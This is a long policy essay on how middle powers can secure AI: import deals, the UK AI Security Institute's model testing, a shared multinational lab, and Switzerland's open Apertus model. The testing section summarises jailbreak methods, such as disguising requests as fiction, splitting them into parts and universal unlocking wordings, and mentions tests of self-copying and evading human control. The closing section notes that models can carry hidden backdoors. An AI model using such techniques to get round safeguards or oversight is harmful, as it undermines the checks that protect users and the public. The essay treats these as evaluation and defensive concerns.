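Importers would have less to fear if the exporter also needed something from them. Christopher Landau, America's deputy secretary of state, has argued that no single country controls every part of the AI supply chain, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data. Japan makes semiconductor equipment, and other countries have minerals that chipmakers need. German manufacturers hold records of how factories run, which developers could use to train models for industry.

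A government could guarantee that its companies will keep supplying the machines or memory for as long as the United States keeps supplying models. The Netherlands is the best-placed country to do this because it has ASML, but guywj observes in *The Future's Not Set*, a blog post replying to Leicht, that the company has brought the country almost no leverage and has, if anything, attracted more American pressure. The United States can answer a Dutch threat with measures on trade, finance or military protection, where it is far stronger.

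Leicht proposes that middle powers pool these assets and negotiate as a group. His list, taken from an article by Judith Dada, also includes Canadian and Norwegian energy and British talent and security expertise. He concedes that Washington could still break up the group by dealing with its members one at a time. But a jointly owned frontier lab, which he estimates would cost $500 billion, has the same weakness, and bargaining is much cheaper to try. If the talks failed, the countries would still have an alliance they could use to build the lab.

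*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, is more doubtful. It argues that a country has leverage only if it can endure American retaliation, whether in AI or in other trade, and that few middle powers could. This fits the experience of China, which used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that Donald Trump began in 2025, and is large enough to withstand the consequences. Trump responded by trying harder to find minerals at home and among allies, so using a chokepoint also encourages the other side to find other suppliers.

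The coalition's retaliation might also take effect too late. If ASML stopped shipping machines, those already in Taiwan would keep printing chips, and American labs might not feel the shortage for many months. By then, an American cut-off would already have done its damage. Withholding industrial data is an even weaker threat, because a company cannot take back data it has already handed over. These assets may therefore help a country more while it negotiates a contract than after a cut-off has begun.

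### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States has its own plan, called Pax Silica, for pooling these assets under its leadership. The initiative had seven signatories when it began in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026 (Kertai 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*). Members agree to work together on minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". In return, they get one sentence about access in the declaration, under which signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology (printed in NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*).

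"Endeavor" is only a promise to try, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the text as a non-binding declaration of intent. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, while the American order against foreign users of Anthropic's models was still in force. Signing gave the EU no right to object to the order. In November, ten members, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration on protecting supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the new declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

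Washington has also considered making membership of Pax Silica exclusive. *Exclusive-US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. Officials wrote that no country could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that made conflicting demands. The draft did not name China, but an American official made clear that Beijing's new AI organisation was the target. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change.

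The reported draft does not forbid an ally from building its own lab or negotiating jointly with other allies. It would mainly hurt countries that want to play Washington and Beijing off against each other. Leicht prefers American suppliers but thinks this tactic may suit some middle powers. Chinese supply may also become less dependable, because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, Martina reports.

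### When slightly weaker AI means defeat

Trade theory usually measures a country's total gains, and a country that buys slightly worse tractors than its neighbour can still bring in its harvest. But *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that in national security and winner-take-most markets, a small gap in AI can create a weakness that an enemy exploits or a lead that keeps growing. The paper compares a country without frontier AI to a sailing navy facing steamships. Gains from trade would do little to make up for such a defeat.

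Whether America keeps selling matters a great deal in these contests, and the essay gives several reasons to expect it to hold something back. Labs already limit some models to approved users for safety reasons, which gives governments a ready-made way to grant or refuse access. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, reportedly told Japan's government on a trip there that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. The next treasury secretary can withhold such access.

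The essay also disputes the idea that a country's strengths are fixed. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against steelmaking because the country had no iron ore and a small home market, and Japan's nearby mills were far more efficient. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to the new steelmaker POSCO. South Korea built the mill anyway, and by 1985 POSCO was making steel more cheaply than its leading Japanese rival. In the earlier example, years of investment might raise the middle power's output from 1 unit of AI to 6 for the same money, while its machinery output stayed at 5. It would then give up only about 0.83 units of machinery for each unit of AI, while the Americans give up one. It should therefore export AI, even though the Americans would still be better at making it.

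Leicht in effect replies that the Americans will keep advancing too. If their output doubles to 20 units of AI over the same years, they give up only half a unit of machinery for each unit of AI and regain the advantage. POSCO was trying to catch up in an industry whose leaders did not multiply their capacity every couple of years. It is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded, so it is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

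The objection also weakens the case for the essay's own remedy. The essay proposes that national labs improve on open-weight models and provide "an always-on fallback", rather than compete with the best American models. But if a country with a slightly weaker model loses the war or the market, a country relying on the fallback would lose too. A country that cannot build the best models must import them, so where small gaps are decisive, the argument supports securing supply from American labs.

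A fallback is still worth having because it would keep ministries and hospitals working if imports stopped, and because a buyer with a decent alternative can refuse a bad offer. Leicht accepts much of this when he suggests keeping Mistral going for its neighbours, and *Against Comparative Advantage* agrees with him that access to American models should remain the priority. But Leicht would be content with one modest developer shared among close allies, while the essay calls for state-backed labs in individual countries, supported by large domestic companies, as SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's.

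## The case for a public safety institute

A government that buys American AI, or keeps a weaker model of its own in reserve, still needs to know how the best models could help a hacker or a hostile state. Supporters of safety institutes argue that a country can learn this for a small fraction of what a frontier lab costs. The institute hires researchers who could work at a lab, gets permission to test the labs' models, and uses the results to warn people, improve the country's defences and gain influence abroad.

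Testing a model is cheap because the lab has already paid to train it. The testers need only the computing power to run it on their tasks.

In April 2026, AISI published tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, within six days of the company announcing it. Two days later, the government wrote to business leaders about the danger and how to respond (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). In November, AISI's directors warned the prime minister that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they stressed their uncertainty. He read the passage to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

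Burnham is also using AISI in diplomacy. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI will publish proposed standards for them to discuss, and he has offered its expertise to other countries, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Members may read the proposals because they respect British testers. But the compact needs American and Chinese support, as *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out, and neither country is obliged to support it.

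### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agreed to submit new models for testing, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

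When the institute changed its name in February 2025, it also narrowed its focus to security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* notes that critics already suspected the government of losing interest in AI safety.

In July 2026 Burnham abolished the science and technology department that had housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the Cabinet (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*). This puts the institute's experts closer to the people who make decisions, but MPs have found them harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for AISI to confirm one.

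The AI Security Institute (AISI) has to recruit from the same small group of people as the labs, which pay far more than the civil service. Farrell explains that AISI can offer technical experts double the usual government salary because it counts their pay as research and development, a form of capital spending. A faster approval procedure also shortens hiring. AISI's senior researchers have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but what they learned there goes out of date quickly, so it has to keep hiring people who have just left a lab. It also funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants.

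It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public compute. Testers need this compute to run open-weight models and to experiment with safeguards, but not to test closed models, which run on the lab's own machines.

### What the money would buy at a lab

Before it moved, AISI gave its budget as £66 million a year. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, put it at £80 million in December 2026 and contrasted it with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is more than £25,000 for every pound AISI receives. The contrast is a little unfair, because a tester does not need to match the industry's spending on data centres.

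In October, HM Treasury promised AISI an extra £120 million, worth $161 million at the time, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Alphabet would spend that much in about seven hours if its spending this year reached the top of its forecast. The extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund brings the total to about $240 million, which might not pay for even one leading system.

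For AISI, the same £120 million is nearly two years' budget. HM Treasury gave a total but did not say how many years it covers. If it covers three, it adds £40 million a year, which is still a large increase on AISI's annual budget of £66 million.

Other parts of the package pay for people who can act on AISI's warnings. They include £165 million for detecting and treating biological threats, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

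### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts with an agreement about access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends three standard levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access goes further and might include a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. White-box access lets testers examine the model's internal workings, including its weights.

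Testers want that version because they can learn little about a model's ability from its refusals. A model that refuses to plan a cyber attack may still be able to plan one, and someone who steals the weights or gets round the safeguards could use that ability.

The testers then measure what the model can do. AISI wrote a free program for this called Inspect. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to work on them and a rule for scoring the result. The method often includes tools such as a web browser or a command line. AISI tests whether models can help with cyber attacks, copy themselves or evade human control, among other things. Nobody can safely test a biological attack, so testers can instead compare a model's answers to laboratory questions with experts' answers.

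The hardest task for Mythos Preview was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Three successes prove that the model can complete the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

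Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that succeeds one time in five will still fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). It may also fail because the testers stopped it too early. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). This is one reason a testing body needs a growing budget even though it doesn't train models.

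Next, the testers turn the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. They might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts or search for a single wording that unlocks many forbidden answers. They privately report what works to the lab, which can repair the flaw and ask them to try again. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities this way (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

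Ministers also hear about the serious results, and AISI then publishes what it can without giving attackers instructions. A published result does not certify that a model is safe, partly because each country's institute uses its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between AISI's methods and those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

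### Who can demand a model

AISI has no legal right to any of this access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. No public body can require a lab to hand over a model before release, labs have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a dangerous deployment.

The American body, CAISI, was set up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and was renamed in June 2025. It too has worked with labs by agreement. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with both institutes to strengthen the companies' safeguards. But CAISI belongs to the government that controls the labs' exports, which makes its requests harder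 to refuse. An American executive order has also strengthened that government's claim to assess a model before anyone else, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

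| | Can it require access to a model? | Can it stop a model's release or use? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | November 2023 |
| CAISI | Works by agreement | No, but the US government can restrict exports | November 2023 |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if the model is for the EU market | Yes, through the Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The Act does not make labs wait for official approval before they release a general-purpose model, and Farrell wants the EU to add that requirement. The EU in effect has more legal power than Britain but less expertise. Farrell also thinks it should copy AISI's hiring, because the AI Office employs its technology specialists on contracts renewed yearly for at most six years.

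Other countries have smaller institutes. Japan's institute, set up in February 2024 inside a government information-technology agency, writes guides for companies on testing. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at ETRI, a state-funded electronics research centre. Canada launched one the same month with C$50 million over five years, much of it for research. Singapore gave the job in 2024 to an existing Nanyang Technological University centre that studies how to test AI and make it more trustworthy.

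### "No teeth"

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the model to AISI, although the institute later regained early access to the company's models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that a body relying on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory.

AISI also has no power to make a developer reduce a risk and can only advise it to, as Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker said AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the model anyway, and the speaker asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such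 launches.

That example is weaker than it sounds, because skilled testers can usually find some way past a model's safeguards. An institute that blocked every model with a flaw would block nearly all of them. Parliament would first have to decide how serious a flaw must be to justify blocking a model, and the lack of any such threshold is the first gap the committee lists.

Voluntary testing also has the advantage that a lab will show unfinished safeguards more readily to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine it. The arrangement lasts as long as labs value the advice, and they have some reason to. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. He called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent". Only days earlier, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

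Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that goodwill will be enough. He called the episode "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

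McBride is right that early access depends on Washington, but AISI would still be of some use without it. Its staff could open an ordinary account on launch day and download any open-weight model. The government's warning would come late, perhaps by a week or two, and attackers would have the model in the meantime. The loss would be worse for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners, because AISI might never get access to it. The two-year limit is McBride's guess, and his argument is strongest against a country that has only an institute.

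### Making testing mandatory

Several influential people and groups want testing to be compulsory or at least routine. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Metreweli wants developers to open their models to independent researchers before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said in a speech reported in Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026).

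Ministers have wavered over whether to require testing by law. In August 2026 Narayan declined to rule out a law (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). By October he was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing because Britain might lose access to foreign models if it acted alone.

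Reynolds has a point about Britain's size, since it has only about 3% of the world's economy. Its main sanction against a foreign lab would be to keep the lab's model off the British market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, an economy about five times as large as Britain's, and blamed unpredictable regulation. If a lab did the same to Britain, British hospitals and banks would go without the model while hackers elsewhere had it. A ban would also do little to stop people from downloading open-weight models from abroad.

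A British law also could not override an American order, and a lab that the US government had told not to show its model to foreigners would stay out of Britain. Newton-Rex's remedy would therefore work on a lab that had not made the effort to submit its model, but would fail in the situation McBride predicts.

Whether labs would tolerate a testing law depends on what it requires. A duty to submit each model a week or two before its British launch, with a fixed deadline for the testers and no veto, would be a small burden, and labs have often done this voluntarily. They would have much more reason to leave if an official could block a launch for months. Ministers could also publish the names of labs that refuse, or buy AI for public services only from labs that submit their models. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reports that an earlier committee of MPs proposed publishing the names.

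A joint requirement with the EU would be much harder to ignore, since a lab that refused would lose both markets. AISI could supply many of the testers, and the AI Office already has the legal powers. The two would have to agree on a set of tests, and Britain would have to accept rules it no longer has a vote on.

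## The case for a shared lab or a public open-weight model

A country that distrusts foreign suppliers but cannot afford a frontier lab can build a lab jointly with other countries, or maintain a modest open-weight model of its own as a public service. The shared lab would aim for the frontier and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A public model costs tens of millions and only has to be good enough to keep essential services running when better models are unavailable.

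### A lab owned by several states

In *The Moonshot*, published days after Washington cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, Leicht sets aside his usual advice to import AI and works out what it would take for middle powers to build their own. He says some readers will treat the essay as a plan and others as a demonstration that the idea is absurd. He predicts that "none of this will happen", but thinks sceptics like himself have dismissed the idea too readily.

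The likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also like Britain for its researchers and capable civil service, and Japan and South Korea for their chip industries, but he doubts that any of the three would risk its security ties with Washington. They could join later at a higher price. Other countries could pay for a lower tier of access without full voting rights. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers, which would be awkward if Britain stayed out of their largest joint project.

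The lab would work like a private company, because Leicht thinks no other structure has been shown to produce frontier models. A small group of leading researchers would run it from several cities. The lab would spend about $25 billion buying roughly half of the coalition's existing AI industry, including the useful parts of Mistral and Cohere. It would then break up the old firms because, in Leicht's view, the best researchers will not join what many of them regard as failed companies.

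Each government would appoint a "project czar" of about ministerial rank, with a staff modelled on the British taskforce that became AISI. The czars would explain the lab to their governments and warn the lab about political limits, but stay out of its technical work. The states would own most of the lab at first and could sell shares later.

### Where the $500 billion goes

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
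|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres that draw 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Existing AI firms | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

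These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and trusts only the order of magnitude. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years at those salaries would cost $4.8 billion at most. The discrepancy hardly matters because the total depends mainly on the price of chips.

The total is $125 billion a year, roughly half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Meta alone may spend more than that this year. Leicht thinks this comparison makes the project look weaker than it is, because American companies need many of their chips to serve billions of customers, while a new lab could use nearly all of its chips for research.

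He also rejects the idea that Chinese labs have shown how to do this cheaply. The few million dollars often quoted for a Chinese model covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, the coding agents used in the research, and much of the post-training, which has become far more expensive since 2025.

If all goes well, Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and perhaps a frontier model within two years of the lab's launch. Reaching the frontier "helps for about three months", after which the lab needs another model and customers to pay for it. He suggests that governments buy from it first and then push private firms to do the same, which would be expensive for those firms unless the model were as good as its American rivals.

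### Sharing only some of the work

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website that gives its authors' own views, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training, like writing, costs the same however many people use the result, so countries save most by sharing that cost. They could train a model together and then each run it at home for their own citizens.

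The post is optimistic about these countries' resources. It counts 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who moved to California years ago. It also projected that five European "gigafactories" would supply more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. According to Brookings, the EU opened the tender only in July 2026, and the first sites will probably not operate until about mid-2028. Even 500,000 chips across the five sites would be only a sixth of the number in Leicht's plan.

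Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries protect their freedom of choice in the parts of the AI supply chain that matter most and accept dependence elsewhere. They would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing. Each country would keep control of its own applications and of how it uses the shared models.

This coalition would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Brookings proposes starting with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and other machines. Noetra expects to finish its main robotics model around fiscal year 2030. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it too depends on American supply.

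Brookings estimates that even a project with a narrower focus would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that the most plausible European and national schemes could raise only tens of billions. It hopes that public purchasing will help fill the gap. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1% would give the coalition's companies €20 billion in annual sales, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. But most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, and a buyer such as a hospital can redirect only what it now spends on comparable technology.

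Modular sovereignty also solves a different problem from Leicht's. A trustworthy control system for a power grid is useful even if the coalition never builds a leading general model, but it would not help much against an enemy that has such a model.

### What Airbus and Galileo can teach

In the 1960s American companies dominated the airliner market, and no European manufacturer could easily afford to challenge them alone. France and Germany agreed in 1969 to develop the A300 together, and set up the Airbus consortium the next year. The partners split the manufacturing, with French factories making the cockpit, German ones much of the fuselage, British ones the wings and Spanish ones the tail. Governments lent much of the development money on easy terms, and the manufacturers repaid it from sales.

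The A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. After the World Trade Organization ruled in 2011 on the support for Airbus, the American government estimated that the company had received $18 billion in subsidised finance over about four decades. Even adjusted for inflation, that is far less than Leicht's lab would need in four years.

Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a shared cloud and data network. Airbus had its own finances, customers with binding orders and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no single product that anyone was responsible for. It ran pilot projects for years but produced no competitor to the American cloud companies.

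Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, was closer in purpose to sovereign AI. Europeans could already use the American GPS for free, but the American military ran it and could degrade or block their signal. EU ministers approved Galileo in 2002 and hoped to open it in 2008. The companies that were supposed to pay for most of the satellites could not agree on terms, so the EU took over the funding in 2007. The first services began in December 2016. By about 2020 the system had cost roughly €10 billion, around three times the early estimates.

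Both projects eventually succeeded, but they had more time than a frontier AI project would. Airbus had decades to catch up because a good airliner sells for decades, and it built versions of the A300 until 2007. Galileo began service in 2016, eight years late, and was useful because ships still needed to know their position, whereas an AI model that late would be worthless as a frontier model.

Aircraft are also easier to divide among countries than AI training is. A wing made in Wales can travel to an assembly line in Toulouse, but the chips training a single model must exchange results constantly, which favours a few very large sites. The OECD.AI post cites research by France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model. This lets sensitive records stay in their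 own country. But the changes travel much more slowly between countries than within a data centre, and the post does not show that the method works for a frontier model.

### Keeping the members together

Washington could undermine the coalition by persuading individual members to leave. Leicht imagines it offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on the British to refuse. He proposes that members irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and computers at the start. Brookings proposes giving access to shared computers and models only to members that keep contributing.

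Britain has tried both kinds of arrangement. The government withdrew from the Airbus project in 1969, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings under its own contract, so the aircraft survived. Britain later helped pay for Galileo, then lost access to its encrypted service for governments and armed forces when it left the EU. A threat to exclude members who leave is therefore credible, but it deters them only while they expect the project to succeed. If the lab were falling behind, a member would lose little by giving up its stake, and an American offer would look especially good.

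The United States could also refuse to sell the chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond by withholding the lithography machines and raw materials that American chip companies need, and memory chips if East Asian countries joined. This threat is more likely to work against a chip embargo than against a cut-off of models, because an embargo would take effect as slowly as the members' retaliation, giving both sides time to negotiate.

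Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby for the coalition, since Nvidia wants more customers and depends on those supplies. Airbus had a similar ally in General Electric, which made the engines for the first A300s. Brookings wants the coalition to stockpile chips, write software that can move between suppliers, and present mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint rather than as a threat.

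Galileo and Airbus suggest that a shared project can survive American opposition. In 2001 the Pentagon lobbied its European allies against Galileo, and three years later the EU agreed to change the planned signal so that American forces could jam it without disrupting their own. The United States eventually punished Europe over Airbus with tariffs on $7.5 billion of annual imports in 2019, but by then Airbus was one of the world's two major aircraft makers. Neither project, however, gave other countries a technology that Washington considers as powerful as frontier AI.

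Access to coding agents is a weaker point in the plan than access to chips. These agents now do much of the work at a frontier lab, and the new lab would have to rent American ones until it had built its own. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. If the other labs did the same, or the US government ordered them to, the project would slow down immediately.

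Slow decisions are the remaining danger. ITER, a fusion reactor that the OECD.AI post lists among its precedents, is still unfinished twenty years after its members signed the agreement to build it. Even Airbus fell about two years behind schedule on the A380, because its German and French engineers used incompatible versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit.

Leicht tries to avoid this by keeping governments out of the lab's technical decisions. Brookings would let a supermajority decide how to spend large sums, so that no single member could hold up the rest. These rules should help once the lab exists, but they do not settle where to put it or who pays. Leicht expects to add data-centre sites only because some treasuries will want the investment at home.

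### A public model as a fallback

Leicht sees little strategic value in anything smaller. He argues that if Washington restricts access to frontier models, a model some way behind them would not make up for the loss, and if it does not, countries are better off importing. But his argument does not cover a short or partial cut-off, like the eighteen days in June. A tax office that loses its usual model for three weeks mainly needs something that can summarise letters until service returns. A weaker model can do that, provided it is already installed and the staff know how to use it.

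The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) proposes a national laboratory that would adapt open models built by others. The institute thinks it would be a mistake for Britain to train its own rival to ChatGPT. The lab would fine-tune open models for fields such as health and science by training them further on specialised examples. It would also distil large models into small ones by training the small model to imitate the large one's answers. Departments would share the resulting tools, along with safety filters and tests, instead of each building its own.

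The lab would grow out of i.AI, the government's existing team for building AI tools, with a small permanent staff and fellowships for outside programmers. The institute does not propose a budget for it. Three months later, Narayan announced funding to give open-source AI developers access to computers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). The funding helps outside developers but does not create the central lab.

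Another British proposal goes beyond adapting existing models. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* that the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) argued in April 2026 that future breakthroughs were unlikely to come from scale alone. The centre expects them to come from combining techniques and specialised models, and wants Britain to prepare for several possible futures. Leicht has doubts about new methods but would accept such research as part of a broad portfolio.

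A private British model, such as the one Cosine is building, could also serve some of the purposes of a public model. But a company can change its prices or go bankrupt, and a government cannot be sure that the company will publish the weights.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has already built a public model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger version fits on a single server with a few AI chips, so a small public body can run it.

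Most open-weight developers publish the weights but not the training data. The Apertus team published both, along with the code and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The team removed pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, including copies made before the owners objected.

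They also used a training method that ignores the model's errors on a selection of tokens, so the model never learns to complete whole passages word for word. In their tests, this prevented it from reciting text it had seen as many as 128 times. They aimed to build a model that complies with the data rules in the EU's AI Act.

The cost was small by the industry's standards. The team reports 723 tokens per second on each of 4,096 chips. At that rate, the 70-billion version would take about 59 days and 5.8 million GPU hours, more than eleven times Cosine's budget for Lumen Sovereign. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU hour, the run would cost about $17 million. Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecoms company that helped fund the work, puts the total for Apertus and related models at over 10 million GPU hours, in addition to money from the board that oversees the two universities. At the same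 price, those hours would be worth about $30 million.

The results were modest. The table compares the larger Apertus with two free models of about the same size, one released by Meta and one by Alibaba, both in 2024. The scores come from the Apertus team's own tests.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
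| General knowledge in many languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| School maths problems | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition maths | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programming tasks | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

The team attributes the weakness in maths and coding partly to Apertus not having had extra training with rewards for correct answers, which most of the other models had. That does not explain the gap in general knowledge. Apertus did better on languages and culture, where it led the fully open models. But a national model does not necessarily do best on questions about its own country. Before post-training, Apertus scored 60.2% on the team's quiz about Switzerland, while an earlier Llama scored 68.6% and Qwen2.5 scored 72.7%.

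In July 2026 the developers released Apertus 1.5, which can read images, reason before it answers and handle documents four times as long as before. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the larger version trained on another 2 trillion tokens, and promises benchmark results in the weeks after the release. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

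The canton of Ticino works in Italian and has to translate many sensitive documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how the canton's officials now do this with Apertus on a system the canton controls. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. A fallback model suits these jobs because staff can check a translation or a transcript, and slightly lower quality is tolerable.

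### Why not download a better model?

One objection to Apertus is that better models are available for free. A Swiss ministry that downloaded Qwen2.5 in 2024 would have had a stronger fallback a year before Apertus existed. Brookings generally favours building more capacity outside the United States and China, but it also says countries should adapt foreign open models where they can do so safely and cheaply, rather than duplicate them "for symbolic reasons".

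Trust is one reason to build a public model anyway. A developer could train a model to favour its government's views or to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and a customer who has only the weights may struggle to find out. Researchers can't read all 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, but they can search them and repeat parts of the training. The risk of hidden behaviour matters most when a police force or a power company uses a Chinese model, and less for routine office work. A country that worries only about China can download an American model instead.

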